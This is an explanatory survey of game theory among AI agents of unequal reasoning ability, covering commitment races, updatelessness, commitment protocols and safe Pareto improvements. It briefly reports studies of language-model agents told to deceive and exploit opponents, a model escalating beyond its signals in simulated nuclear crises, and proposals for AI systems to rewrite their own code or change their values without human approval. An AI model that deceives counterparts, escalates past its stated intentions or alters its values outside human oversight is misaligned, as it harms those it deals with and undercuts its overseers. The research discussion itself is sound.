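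The two smallest models in the table fall from above 71% to below it. The comparison with the threshold above is only rough, because the benchmark's strategies weren't written to deceive. A program designed to look cooperative would probably be harder to detect. All of these models are also much weaker than today's best.

### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages of ten rounds each. The programs could read each other's code while playing, and between stages the models saw the opponent's previous program and rewrote their own. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins. A player earns a point for taking a coin of their own colour. If they take one of the other player's colour, the other player loses two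 points.

Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation (the cooperative agents), and some to deceive where it helped. All three types earned most against the cooperative agents, so moderate exploitation took place. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to use feints regularly, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. In simulated evolution, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

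The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat. The models still reacted to what they had seen, and a judge model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous one. The models thus did much of the adapting themselves between stages instead of building code analysis into their programs. Similarly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was unreliable.

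Every agent in these matches used the same model, Kimi K2, so the matches don't show whether a stronger model gains by reading a weaker one's programs. The prediction test used only programs written by people. *RevengeBench* studies one-way reading, but the program its challenger reads is fixed and can't respond, so the benchmark measures exploitation, not whether cooperation survives.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to write a best response to another agent's code. The model then improves its program using the game's payoffs and tests that check whether the code runs. They report that this works in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid. Agents in these games benefit from coordinating, so a player that reads the other's code and best-responds usually helps both. The results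 therefore don't show what would happen in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best response is to defect.

### Code that is readable but hard to understand

Even a very short program can be hard to understand. Critch and colleagues described DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, the other program defects". They wrote that it would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough budget, it defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, the statement is true because its "if" part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

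Other programs are hard to verify because they rely on stronger assumptions than the programs reading them do. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs called WaitFairBot, whose members cooperate only if a sufficiently strong proof system is consistent and proves that the other program will cooperate. The other program needs an even stronger system to prove that a member of this family will cooperate. Any proof-based program of the kind they study will fail to cooperate with some members of the family if it defects against a program that always defects.

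Neural networks are a more practical case. Lin and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of a neural network has access to its weights, but other agents can't make sense of them. If a simple program and a large neural network have complete access to each other, the network may be able to work out what the program will do, while the program learns nothing useful about the network. This is the one-way case again, even though neither side has hidden anything. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the network's owner can't credibly cooperate, so both players end up with only 1, despite the network's greater reasoning power.

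The stronger player could avoid this by submitting a short program to play in the network's place. It could also supply a proof that the program will cooperate, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The proof would help a weaker player that could not find it alone, but not one whose budget is too small to check it. The short program must also decide without consulting the neural network during play. Otherwise, the weaker player again cannot predict what it will do.

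Another arrangement, in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, has players write their strategies in ordinary language and a language model interpret both. Differences in the players' reading ability could then matter less, since neither has to analyse the other's strategy, but a stronger player may still be better at writing a strategy that the interpreter misreads.

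## Who gains by committing first, the stronger reasoner or the weaker?

In Chicken, a program that always dares beats any opponent who can read it and best-responds, so each player wants to be the one who submits it. The rules of a Stackelberg game determine who commits first, but two AI agents disputing a resource may have no such rules. Each then gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to, which leads to a commitment race. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), which builds on discussions that began in 2009, explains how agents get into such races and why the races can end badly.

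### Bullies and cowards

The argument concerns agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so it treats another agent's threat as a fact to plan around.

This makes the agent a bully, in Kokotajlo's terms, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It also makes the agent a coward, because it gives in to any credible threat when resisting would leave it worse off. Reputation usually restrains both tendencies. Even a purely calculating child won't hand over lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. But reputation may not restrain them when the stakes are high enough or when reputation matters little.

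When two such agents meet, each knows that either of them would yield to any commitment it learned the other had made. So each wants to commit before it finds out what the other has done.

Whether an agent commits first depends, Kokotajlo writes, on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, not on clock time. In a game of chicken, a driver who disables the steering wheel at noon gains nothing if the other driver does the same at one o'clock without having looked. An agent that correctly predicts what its opponent will commit to next year may start giving way today. Because thinking about an opponent is one way to learn about its commitments, an agent that would give way to a commitment it predicts has a reason to commit before it has thought much.

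Leading also differs from moving early when the players are learning algorithms. The leader is the side that the other adapts to. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), two sides that adjust at the same rate are playing the simultaneous game, not a Stackelberg game.

Committing hastily becomes disastrous when neither agent knows about the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to punish anyone who bullies it. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

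The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards of fair division, but they can conflict. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gotten, which is 66.7 hours for the first and 33.3 for the second. If the first agent punishes anyone who leaves it less than 66.7 hours and the second punishes anyone who leaves it less than 50, no division satisfies both.

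### The price of committing blind

Suppose a driver in Chicken must decide whether to disable its steering wheel without knowing whether the other driver already has. Let *q* be the probability that the other has. An uncommitted driver swerves when it sees that the other can't turn, and two uncommitted drivers both swerve.

If neither driver can see whether the other has committed, committing has the same payoffs as daring in ordinary Chicken. When the other driver commits with probability *q*, committing has an average payoff of 1 − 11*q* and waiting has one of −*q*, so committing is better only if *q* is below 10%. If each driver commits with a probability of exactly 10%, both commit and crash in 1% of encounters.

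The 1% figure depends on both drivers estimating *q* correctly. If each instead puts it at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from waiting, so both commit and they crash for certain. Higher stakes make well-informed drivers more careful. If each driver loses 100 in a crash instead of 10, the threshold falls to 1% and the crash rate to one in 10,000. But drivers who both underestimate *q* by enough still crash.

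A driver who could check the other's steering wheel first would do better. It would swerve if the other had committed and commit if not, for an average of 1 − 2*q*. When *q* is 5%, this is 0.90, compared with 0.45 without checking. But the other driver may commit during the time it takes to check. When *q* is 5%, checking first is still better unless an opponent who hasn't yet committed has more than about a 24% chance of doing so during the delay. When *q* is 1%, the limit is only about 4.5%. So the less likely it seems that the opponent has already committed, the less delay a driver should accept in order to check.

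### Why the stronger reasoner might win

A commitment permanently gives up flexibility, so an agent that can't foresee the consequences has reason to hesitate. A stronger reasoner can find a good commitment sooner and is less likely to regret it. On this view, more capable agents should usually win the race to commit first.

The stronger reasoner may also be better at binding itself. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by changing its own code, whereas people can rarely bind themselves for life. As a toddler, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. The threat would have been far more serious if she could have committed to it.

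Others also have to believe the commitment. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reviews the difficulties of making one credible: contracts leave gaps and cost money to enforce, reputation works only if players are patient and can monitor each other accurately, and a program's owner may change it after the other side has inspected it. An agent that understands these mechanisms well can choose one the other side will trust and find loopholes in the other side's commitments.

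In the Chicken calculation, a driver who can check instantly earns 9*q* more on average than one who has to commit without checking, given the same *q*. When *q* is 5%, the difference is 0.45.

### Why the weaker reasoner might win

That comparison treats *q* as fixed, but the weaker reasoner can decide whether to commit based on what it expects from the stronger one. If it knows that the stronger driver will check and then swerve, it should always commit. Then *q* is 1, and the driver who checks gets −1.

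*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a demand game in which the weaker reasoner gets the larger share. A human and an AI agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human, who knows little about the agent except that it is a very good predictor, writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would earn it nothing.

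The human needs only one correct belief about the agent and doesn't have to predict it in detail. Suppose the human thinks the agent might be an ordinary player who always writes 5, rather than a predictor. Writing 5 would earn the human $5 in either case, while writing 9 would earn $9 against a predictor and nothing against the ordinary player. Writing 9 is the better choice if the chance of facing a predictor is above 5/9, or about 56%.

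A similar puzzle in decision theory involves no bargaining. *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, a forum post, describes it as a type of problem where more computing power appears to hurt the agent that has it. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An agent powerful enough to simulate the predictor can work out what is in the closed box, and may then see no reason to leave the second box behind. A much weaker predictor can foresee this with a short general argument, so it leaves the closed box empty.

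Kokotajlo accepts that a commitment race is partly a race for knowledge, but denies that more knowledge means more power. An ignorant agent can commit to a plan that favours itself, with war as the alternative. An opponent will go along with the plan if it knows enough to foresee this commitment and is cowardly enough to care only about the consequences. Gilboa and Samet's small machines blackmailed a more capable opponent in the same way, and the simulator in the Commitment Game could lose because it was certain to look.

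The weaker reasoner also has the advantage of not having to announce its commitment, because the stronger reasoner will discover it anyway. But the stronger reasoner's commitment works only if the weaker one learns of it in time and believes it. The table shows the results in Chicken.

| What happens | Weaker gets | Stronger gets |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker commits, stronger foresees this and swerves | +1 | −1 |
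| Stronger commits, weaker learns of this and swerves | −1 | +1 |
| Stronger commits, weaker commits without learning of it | −10 | −10 |
| Neither commits | 0 | 0 |

Both reasoners risk the outcome in the third row. A stronger reasoner who expects to meet stubborn opponents has a reason to commit before studying any of them. If the weaker reasoner thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the stronger one has already committed, it should wait. The weaker reasoner therefore benefits from its ignorance only against an opponent who studies it first and then best-responds.

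### Updatelessness as an escape

If agents lose by reacting to what they learn, one way to avoid this is to be updateless, which means following the policy they would have chosen before learning it. Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail example to show why this can help. A researcher has a computer virus that would cost both the researcher and an AI trading agent at least $150 million, unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher has the agent's source code, can predict perfectly what it will do, and releases the virus only if confident that it will pay.

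An agent that decides after the release will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An updateless agent instead compares policies. Paying would cost it $100 million, but refusing would cost nothing, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus. The agent would therefore refuse even if it saw the virus at work.

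An updateless agent doesn't need to disable a steering wheel, since it already acts as its earlier self would have committed to act. But Kokotajlo describes becoming updateless as making many commitments at once, which an agent has a strong incentive to do as soon as possible. This counts against the conclusion some people draw that updateless agents have no reason to race. The predictor that settles for $1 in the demand game is also an updateless agent. Refusing works against the blackmailer, who can foresee it, but would gain nothing against a human who would write 9 anyway.

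Critics of this escape argue that an updateless policy is only as good as the beliefs behind it. Suppose an updateless driver in Chicken initially sees a 15% chance that the other driver will dare whatever happens and an 85% chance that the other will foresee its policy and best-respond. A policy of swerving whenever the other dares earns −1 either way, because an opponent who foresees it will dare. A policy of always daring earns 1 − 11 × 0.15 = −0.65 on average, so the driver adopts it. The driver then keeps daring even after learning that the other won't turn.

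By the same comparison, daring is the better choice for any starting estimate below 2/11, or about 18%. Two updateless drivers who both start below that figure will crash every time, even if each has read the other's commitment in full. Two ordinary drivers who could still turn would avoid any collision they saw coming.

An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can therefore adapt to the facts and correct its early mistakes, but it is easier to exploit because others can take advantage of that dependence. It can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and only then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, an opponent can exploit this too, and if it doesn't, the agent in effect made the decision beforehand.

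Defenders reply that updatelessness never requires an agent to stay ignorant, because the agent can learn anything it likes and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Critics agree, but point out that the earlier self has to decide which information to react to while it knows little. Two agents that start with different beliefs may make incompatible choices about this.

One compromise is for an agent to ignore observations for strategic purposes but act on the results of its own calculations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. But it would lose some bargaining power to opponents who committed before doing the same calculations, and other agents might not adopt the same restraint.

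### Would very capable agents avoid the race?

The optimists' main argument is that a sensible agent wouldn't simply yield. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, regard $5 each as fair, and one demands $9. If the other agrees with a probability slightly below 5/9, the demand earns a little under $5 on average, less than it would by asking for half. The responder can treat any demand *d* greater than $5 the same way by agreeing with a probability just below 5/*d*, so committing earlier doesn't help the agent making the demand.

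This policy deters only opponents who take it into account. Against the human in the demand game, who writes 9 regardless, it would earn the predictor about $0.56 on average instead of $1. The policy also assumes that the agents agree on what is fair. By the same logic, an opponent could respond with a policy that punishes anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own. Which of the two should give way depends on how likely each kind of opponent is, and agents may have formed different beliefs about this early on.

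*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, offers another reason for optimism. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It argues that agents don't need to hurry, because each only has to commit before reading the other's commitment, and each chooses when to read it. So each can think for as long as it likes, commit to a reasonable share, and then read what the other has committed to.

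The two claims might still add up to more than the whole, and the post proposes a rule to keep the damage small. Each side destroys whatever the other takes beyond what the first side's claim left over. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. Without this further penalty, a side would lose nothing by claiming 70% in the hope that its opponent had asked for only 30%. If both sides claim 51%, each ends up with 47%. Larger disagreements destroy much more. Claims of 60% would leave each side with 20%, and claims of two-thirds would leave both with nothing.

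The author soon became less confident. In a note dated 13 April, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be influenced before committing. By 16 April the author had found a possibly fatal flaw. A player could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had made an unshakeable demand without realising the player would yield. By the post's own reasoning, this exception has no downside, since it rewards only opponents whose decision it could not have affected. But if sophisticated players all add it, an agent that makes an extreme demand without thinking about how others will respond gets what it wants.

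This brings back the weaker reasoner's advantage in a purer form. The human in the demand game wrote 9 expecting the agent to yield, so the exception wouldn't apply, but it would apply to a player who wrote 9 out of habit. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that refusing such demands still makes sense, because it punishes the earlier decision to become unshakeable and so makes that decision rarer. The author thought this might be a better account than the original one. It works only if even a fairly simple agent can anticipate the refusal in some way.

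Greater intelligence may not solve the problem, because the problem gets harder as the other players get smarter. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a program improves, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. More capable agents could find better ways to coordinate, and also better ways to take a slightly larger share.

*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies interactions in which agents influence each other without communicating or having any other causal effect on one another. A commenter on the paper notes that some recent models consider whether their counterpart reasons as they do, which seems to help them avoid defecting against exact copies. The commenter warns that a model may be exploited if it expects a different model to reason as it does, and reports some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

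Kokotajlo replies to the optimists that agents would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit a little earlier than the others, when it is less wise than it will be later. A mature system might see the danger clearly and still be bound by a commitment it made early on. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default, or even that the problem is certainly a big one.

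The remaining disagreement is about which agents will exist and what they will believe when they first commit. The optimists' argument is most convincing for agents that can anticipate each other's refusals and share a standard of fairness. It gives little reassurance about an early AI system whose opponent can't anticipate its refusals and doesn't share its standard of fairness.

### Few models and fewer tests

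There is little formal work on commitment races themselves. Related models let players commit but fix the order in advance. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) builds on economist Ludovic Renou's 2009 commitment game, in which each player first makes a commitment and then chooses an action. Players who commit to ruling out their own threats can make everyone better off, though not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

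*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) compares different orders of commitment. One player learns a fact and sends a message about it, and the other then acts. Before either learns anything, they can commit to payments. The model covers the cases where only one player commits, where both commit at once, and where either commits after seeing the other's choice. The rules determine which case applies, so neither player can get ahead by committing sooner. A model of the race to commit first would also have to let players choose when to commit and how long to think beforehand.

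Experiments with language models mostly study promises that the models are free to break. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a repeated game structured like Chicken, in which both models send a non-binding message before each round. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigns each model a public promise and tests whether the model breaks it when doing so would bring a higher payoff. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models on Chicken with an ordinary and an amplified penalty for crashing, but the players move simultaneously and can't bind themselves.

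*GT-HarmBench* (2026) comes closer to a binding commitment. Some of its prompts tell the model that the other party has signed a contract committing it to a particular action, with significant penalties. These prompts make the model a follower, so they don't test whether it would rush to commit first.

In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model made a private plan, then a public announcement, and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, which produced payoff gaps that lasted from the first round to the last. In a race to commit first in Chicken, a model that treats announcements as binding might swerve in response to a bluff, and one that treats them as cheap talk might ignore a real commitment.

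Models can reason about commitment even when a game's rules don't prompt them to. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built its credibility. At middle levels, 70% of the time, it went further than it had signalled. GPT-5.2 became credible mainly for its passivity, the worst reputation for a player to have in a commitment race.

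## What could keep AI agents out of a race to commit?

Agents race to commit because each expects the other to give way to a commitment that can't change. The most direct remedy is for agents to no longer reliably give way. Other proposals assume that agents will still make hasty demands, and either let them withdraw those demands or limit the damage when two demands clash.

### Refusing some of the time

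When two agents divide $10, the responder can randomly refuse unfair demands just often enough that demanding more than the fair $5 earns no more on average. For example, it accepts a $6 demand slightly less than 5/6 of the time, so the demander averages just under $5. The responder refuses larger demands more often, so more money is lost.

| Demand | Responder agrees just under | Demander averages just under | Responder averages about | Money lost |
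|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$6** | 83% of the time | $5 | $3.33 | 17% |
| **$7.50** | 67% | $5 | $1.67 | 33% |
| **$9** | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | 44% |

Refusing costs the responder money too. It would get $4 by accepting every $6 demand, but averages $3.33 under this policy. The responder therefore gains from the policy only if it leads more than 40% of the opponents who would have demanded $6 to ask for $5 instead.

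The main objection is that the two sides may honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose the first agent believes it deserves $6 and the second believes in an equal split. When the first proposes its division, the second refuses one time in six. When the second proposes $5 each, the first thinks the second is entitled to only $4, so it refuses one time in five and both average $4. Neither is trying to exploit the other, yet on average they lose a sixth or a fifth of the money. Two rigid commitments would lose all of it.

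The policy suits a weaker reasoner in one respect: the responder doesn't have to understand the thinking behind a demand. But it does have to know how much there is to divide. If the true sum is $14 and the stronger side reports $10, the responder will accept $5 as an equal split, and the stronger side will keep $9. The opponent must also be unable to predict the responder's random choices. Otherwise, it would demand $9 whenever the responder was going to agree and $5 the rest of the time, for an average of about $7.22.

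### Time to take a commitment back

The boomerang protocol tries to prevent crashes between agents that commit before hearing of each other's commitments. Its name comes from a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out. Agents register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each one. The system then applies three rules:

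1. A commitment stays tentative for a fixed period, such as one minute, before it binds.
2. During that period, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw it. The agent submits this decision in a coded form that hides it but prevents later changes, and reveals it after the deadline.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's only if its own deadline comes later.

Suppose Alice commits to daring in Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later because he hasn't yet heard about her commitment. Bob's deadline for withdrawing is later than Alice's, so he can submit the decision "withdraw my commitment if Alice keeps hers". Alice keeps hers, so Bob withdraws and swerves, which avoids a crash.

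A fourth rule lets Alice's decision depend on Bob's, despite her earlier deadline, so Bob can improve on this result. In the protocol's version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 10 and the other gets −20. Bob could offer to stop, admit defeat and pay Alice 1 if she stops too. Alice would then get 11 and Bob −1.

One critic objected that Bob was always free not to commit, and that Alice would make an irrevocable commitment elsewhere if the delay threatened her lead. The protocol's defenders replied that the delay preserves her lead and helps a driver who committed only because news of the other's commitment arrived late, and who would now prefer to back down. They thus concede that the later mover still gives way. Agents would still race to register first, and the faster one would usually win.

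Better prediction can upset this order, so that a slow but stubborn driver could beat a fast one who predicts well. The coded message hides Bob's decision but not the reasoning that produced it. If Alice can run a copy of Bob and sees that he will keep his commitment whatever she does, she should withdraw hers before her deadline.

The weaker side can check the registered times and deadlines without any special ability, but it can't easily check whether its opponent has also made a binding commitment outside the system. The protocol therefore depends on nearly everyone using the same system and penalising commitments made elsewhere.

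### Commitments that depend on each other

An agent could avoid committing blind by making its commitment depend on the other side's. Such commitments can contradict each other, as *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other commitment itself rather than on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement must then specify a definite price for every advertisement the other might publish.

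In one example, a divorce has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses can hire one, and their lawyers will cooperate.

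The theorem extends this to every two-player game. It resembles the folk theorem for program equilibrium, but it also covers outcomes that the players can reach only with a lottery that neither can rig. In one such lottery, each player secretly picks heads or tails, and the result depends on whether the picks match. In Chicken, this lottery could decide who dares. Neither player has to commit, because each also has the option of playing the original game and keeping its choice private.

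This theorem doesn't select an equilibrium either, so two agents can still submit commitments that clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused on conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before verification is complete.

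Each system could add an exception that cancels its demand if the two demands are incompatible. But an opponent that sees the exception can safely demand more, which gives each system a reason to leave it out. The exception is especially risky for a weaker reasoner that can't keep its code private.

### Revealing a secret on conditions

Agents may also fight because one has private information that it can't safely reveal. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries disputing a territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a strong or a weak army. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack.

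Suppose the territory is worth 100, war costs each side 10, and the second country has a 70% chance of winning if it is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. A strong second country expects 60 from war and a weak one expects 20. If the first country offers 20, a weak opponent accepts and a strong one fights. If it offers 60, either accepts. The low offer is better for the first country if it believes the chance of facing a strong opponent is below two-thirds, so it makes that offer and a strong opponent fights. The first country expects 20 from that war. Splitting the territory, with 30 for the first country and 70 for the second, would have given each side 10 more than war.

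Conditional disclosure makes this split possible. The second country admits the inspectors only if the first has committed to the split and to leaving the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such commitments, every efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could get under punishment can be an equilibrium. An outcome is efficient if no player can gain without another losing.

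If an agent breaks the arrangement, the others punish it partly by withholding their secrets. This punishment is less of a threat to a stronger reasoner if it can work out those secrets anyway. Sharing code to prove a commitment may also reveal secrets stored in the code.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed environment. The copies inspect each other in full and report only what the commitments allow, and the environment deletes its contents if either copy tries to send out anything else. The weaker agent must verify that the environment is sealed, and its copy must still understand the other's commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained neural networks could do this unless their developers coordinated.

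### Making conflict less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on a fair division, or even predict how their bargaining would have gone.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) illustrates this with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. By default, the commissions raise armies, and if both demand the desert, there is a war. The governments can instead tell their commissions to raise no army, to send only a leader to make any demand, and to treat conflicting demands as if they had caused a war. The payoffs below are illustrative, with Aliceland's first.

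| | Real payoffs with armies | Real payoffs without armies | Payoffs the commissions use without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −2, −2 | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions use the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. Neither country loses bargaining power, and conflicting demands no longer lead to war. The argument assumes that the commissions play two games with the same structure in the same way. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses assumptions of this kind to help someone choose which game a group of agents should play.

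Each country must be able to see the other's instructions and make its own depend on them. Otherwise, one could secretly raise an army and invade its unarmed neighbour. A weaker country that can't verify the other's instructions is safer keeping its army.

In some games, only one side has to change its instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. The first has an incentive to steal it, so the second restricts access, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second no longer needs the restrictions. Only the second robot's owner has to verify a commitment, which helps if that owner is the weaker side and the commitment is simple enough to check.

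Deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete under Oesterheld and Conitzer's assumptions. Problems of this kind can be very hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. A stronger reasoner could therefore search for an improvement and let a weaker one check it. The stronger reasoner would probably propose the improvement that favours itself most, but if the assumptions hold, the weaker one would still do at least as well as before.

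A surrogate goal is another example. Suppose an agent guards a valuable archive and changes its goals so that it gives in to threats against a worthless copy just as readily as to threats against the original. If the copy is easier to destroy, an extortionist will threaten it instead and has no reason to demand much more. If the agent refuses, only the copy is lost. For this to work, the extortionist has to verify that the agent's goals have changed.

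The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that developers could rule out such arrangements by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval, and then be unreachable during a crisis. The Center suggests allowing the system to adopt surrogate goals then. The weaker side would have to tell a genuine surrogate goal from a harmful change of values, which may be difficult.

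### When would each agent agree?

An arrangement that would benefit everyone still fails if one side expects to do better by staying out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines when each agent has its own reason to join. In the paper's example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

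DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step to each program. The program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is inefficient and the other program also renegotiates, each program proposes an improvement, and they adopt it if the proposals match. Here they could both propose slot 3. An agent loses nothing by adding this step if it is certain that the others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

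The proposals may not match, though. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two sides that could replace a war over territory with a lottery. One side accepts only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning the war, and the other accepts only equal odds, so they fight.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Each side can safely include outcomes that give the other side no more than that other side's least favourite efficient outcome would, because including them doesn't reward it for bargaining harder. If both sides reason this way, each gets at least what it would get from its own least favourite efficient outcome, which is the same as giving in completely. This minimum is 1 in the meeting example and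 −1 in Chicken, where a crash would have given each side −10.

Expecting this protection can change how agents bargain. Suppose two drivers in Chicken know that the programs will replace a crash with an outcome worth −1 to each, such as a lottery in which they crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve. Daring then earns the same as swerving against a driver who dares, and more than swerving against a driver who swerves. Both drivers may therefore dare and get −1 each, which is worse than the −0.1 each would get on average in the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken.

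The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this problem and expects agents to join only if joining doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. How they could check this is an open question. A weaker reasoner would find it especially hard, because it would have to know what the stronger one would have demanded without the arrangement.

The guarantee also assumes that both sides commit independently and can read each other's programs perfectly. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when one side moves first. A standard format for renegotiation programs would help the weaker side recognise one, but the weaker side would still have to work out what the two original plans would do. If the stronger side's plan relies on a large neural network, the weaker side may be unable to run it.

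*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. These commitments would demand less of a weaker agent at the start, though that agent would still need a way to penalize a broken promise.

In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported an informal impression that the models it had used were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material. It plans systematic tests, partly to find out when models endorse commitments that would rule out these improvements later.

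### Revising a commitment made too early

An updateless agent judges policies by its early beliefs, which may leave out some kinds of opponent entirely. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that when an agent thinks of a new possibility, it should ask what probability it ought to have given that possibility at the start, then switch to the policy that would have been best under those revised early beliefs.

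They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice sees the other driver's move before choosing her own. She gets 0 if she dares and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other driver dares, and −10 if they crash. She assumes that every opponent can predict her policy and will best-respond to it, so she plans to dare whatever the other driver does. But the other driver dares, and it occurs to her that some drivers might dare regardless of her policy.

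Suppose Alice decides that she should have put the chance of such a stubborn driver at 20%. Always daring would then have averaged −2, compared with −1 for swerving whenever the other driver dares, so she swerves. She would keep daring if she put the chance below 10%. The other driver's move makes her think of the possibility of a stubborn driver, but she doesn't treat it as evidence that this particular driver is stubborn.

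An ordinary predictor can exploit this by daring to make Alice think of stubborn drivers. She could protect herself by refusing to revise her policy whenever an opponent could profit from the revision, but then she would crash into drivers who really are stubborn. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always have both the best policy by its current judgement and complete protection from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the best policy, even though it can sometimes be exploited.

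A weaker reasoner is more vulnerable here because there is more it hasn't thought of, and a stronger opponent can choose what to bring to its attention. Alice would benefit from being able to verify which kind of driver she faces. She could then commit to daring against ordinary predictors and swerving only for stubborn drivers, for an average payoff of −0.2 if 20% of drivers are stubborn. A stubborn driver would want Alice to read its code, while an ordinary predictor would want to hide its own. So if drivers can choose whether to let her read their code, one that refuses is probably an ordinary predictor.

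## What happens when stronger AI agents bargain with weaker ones?

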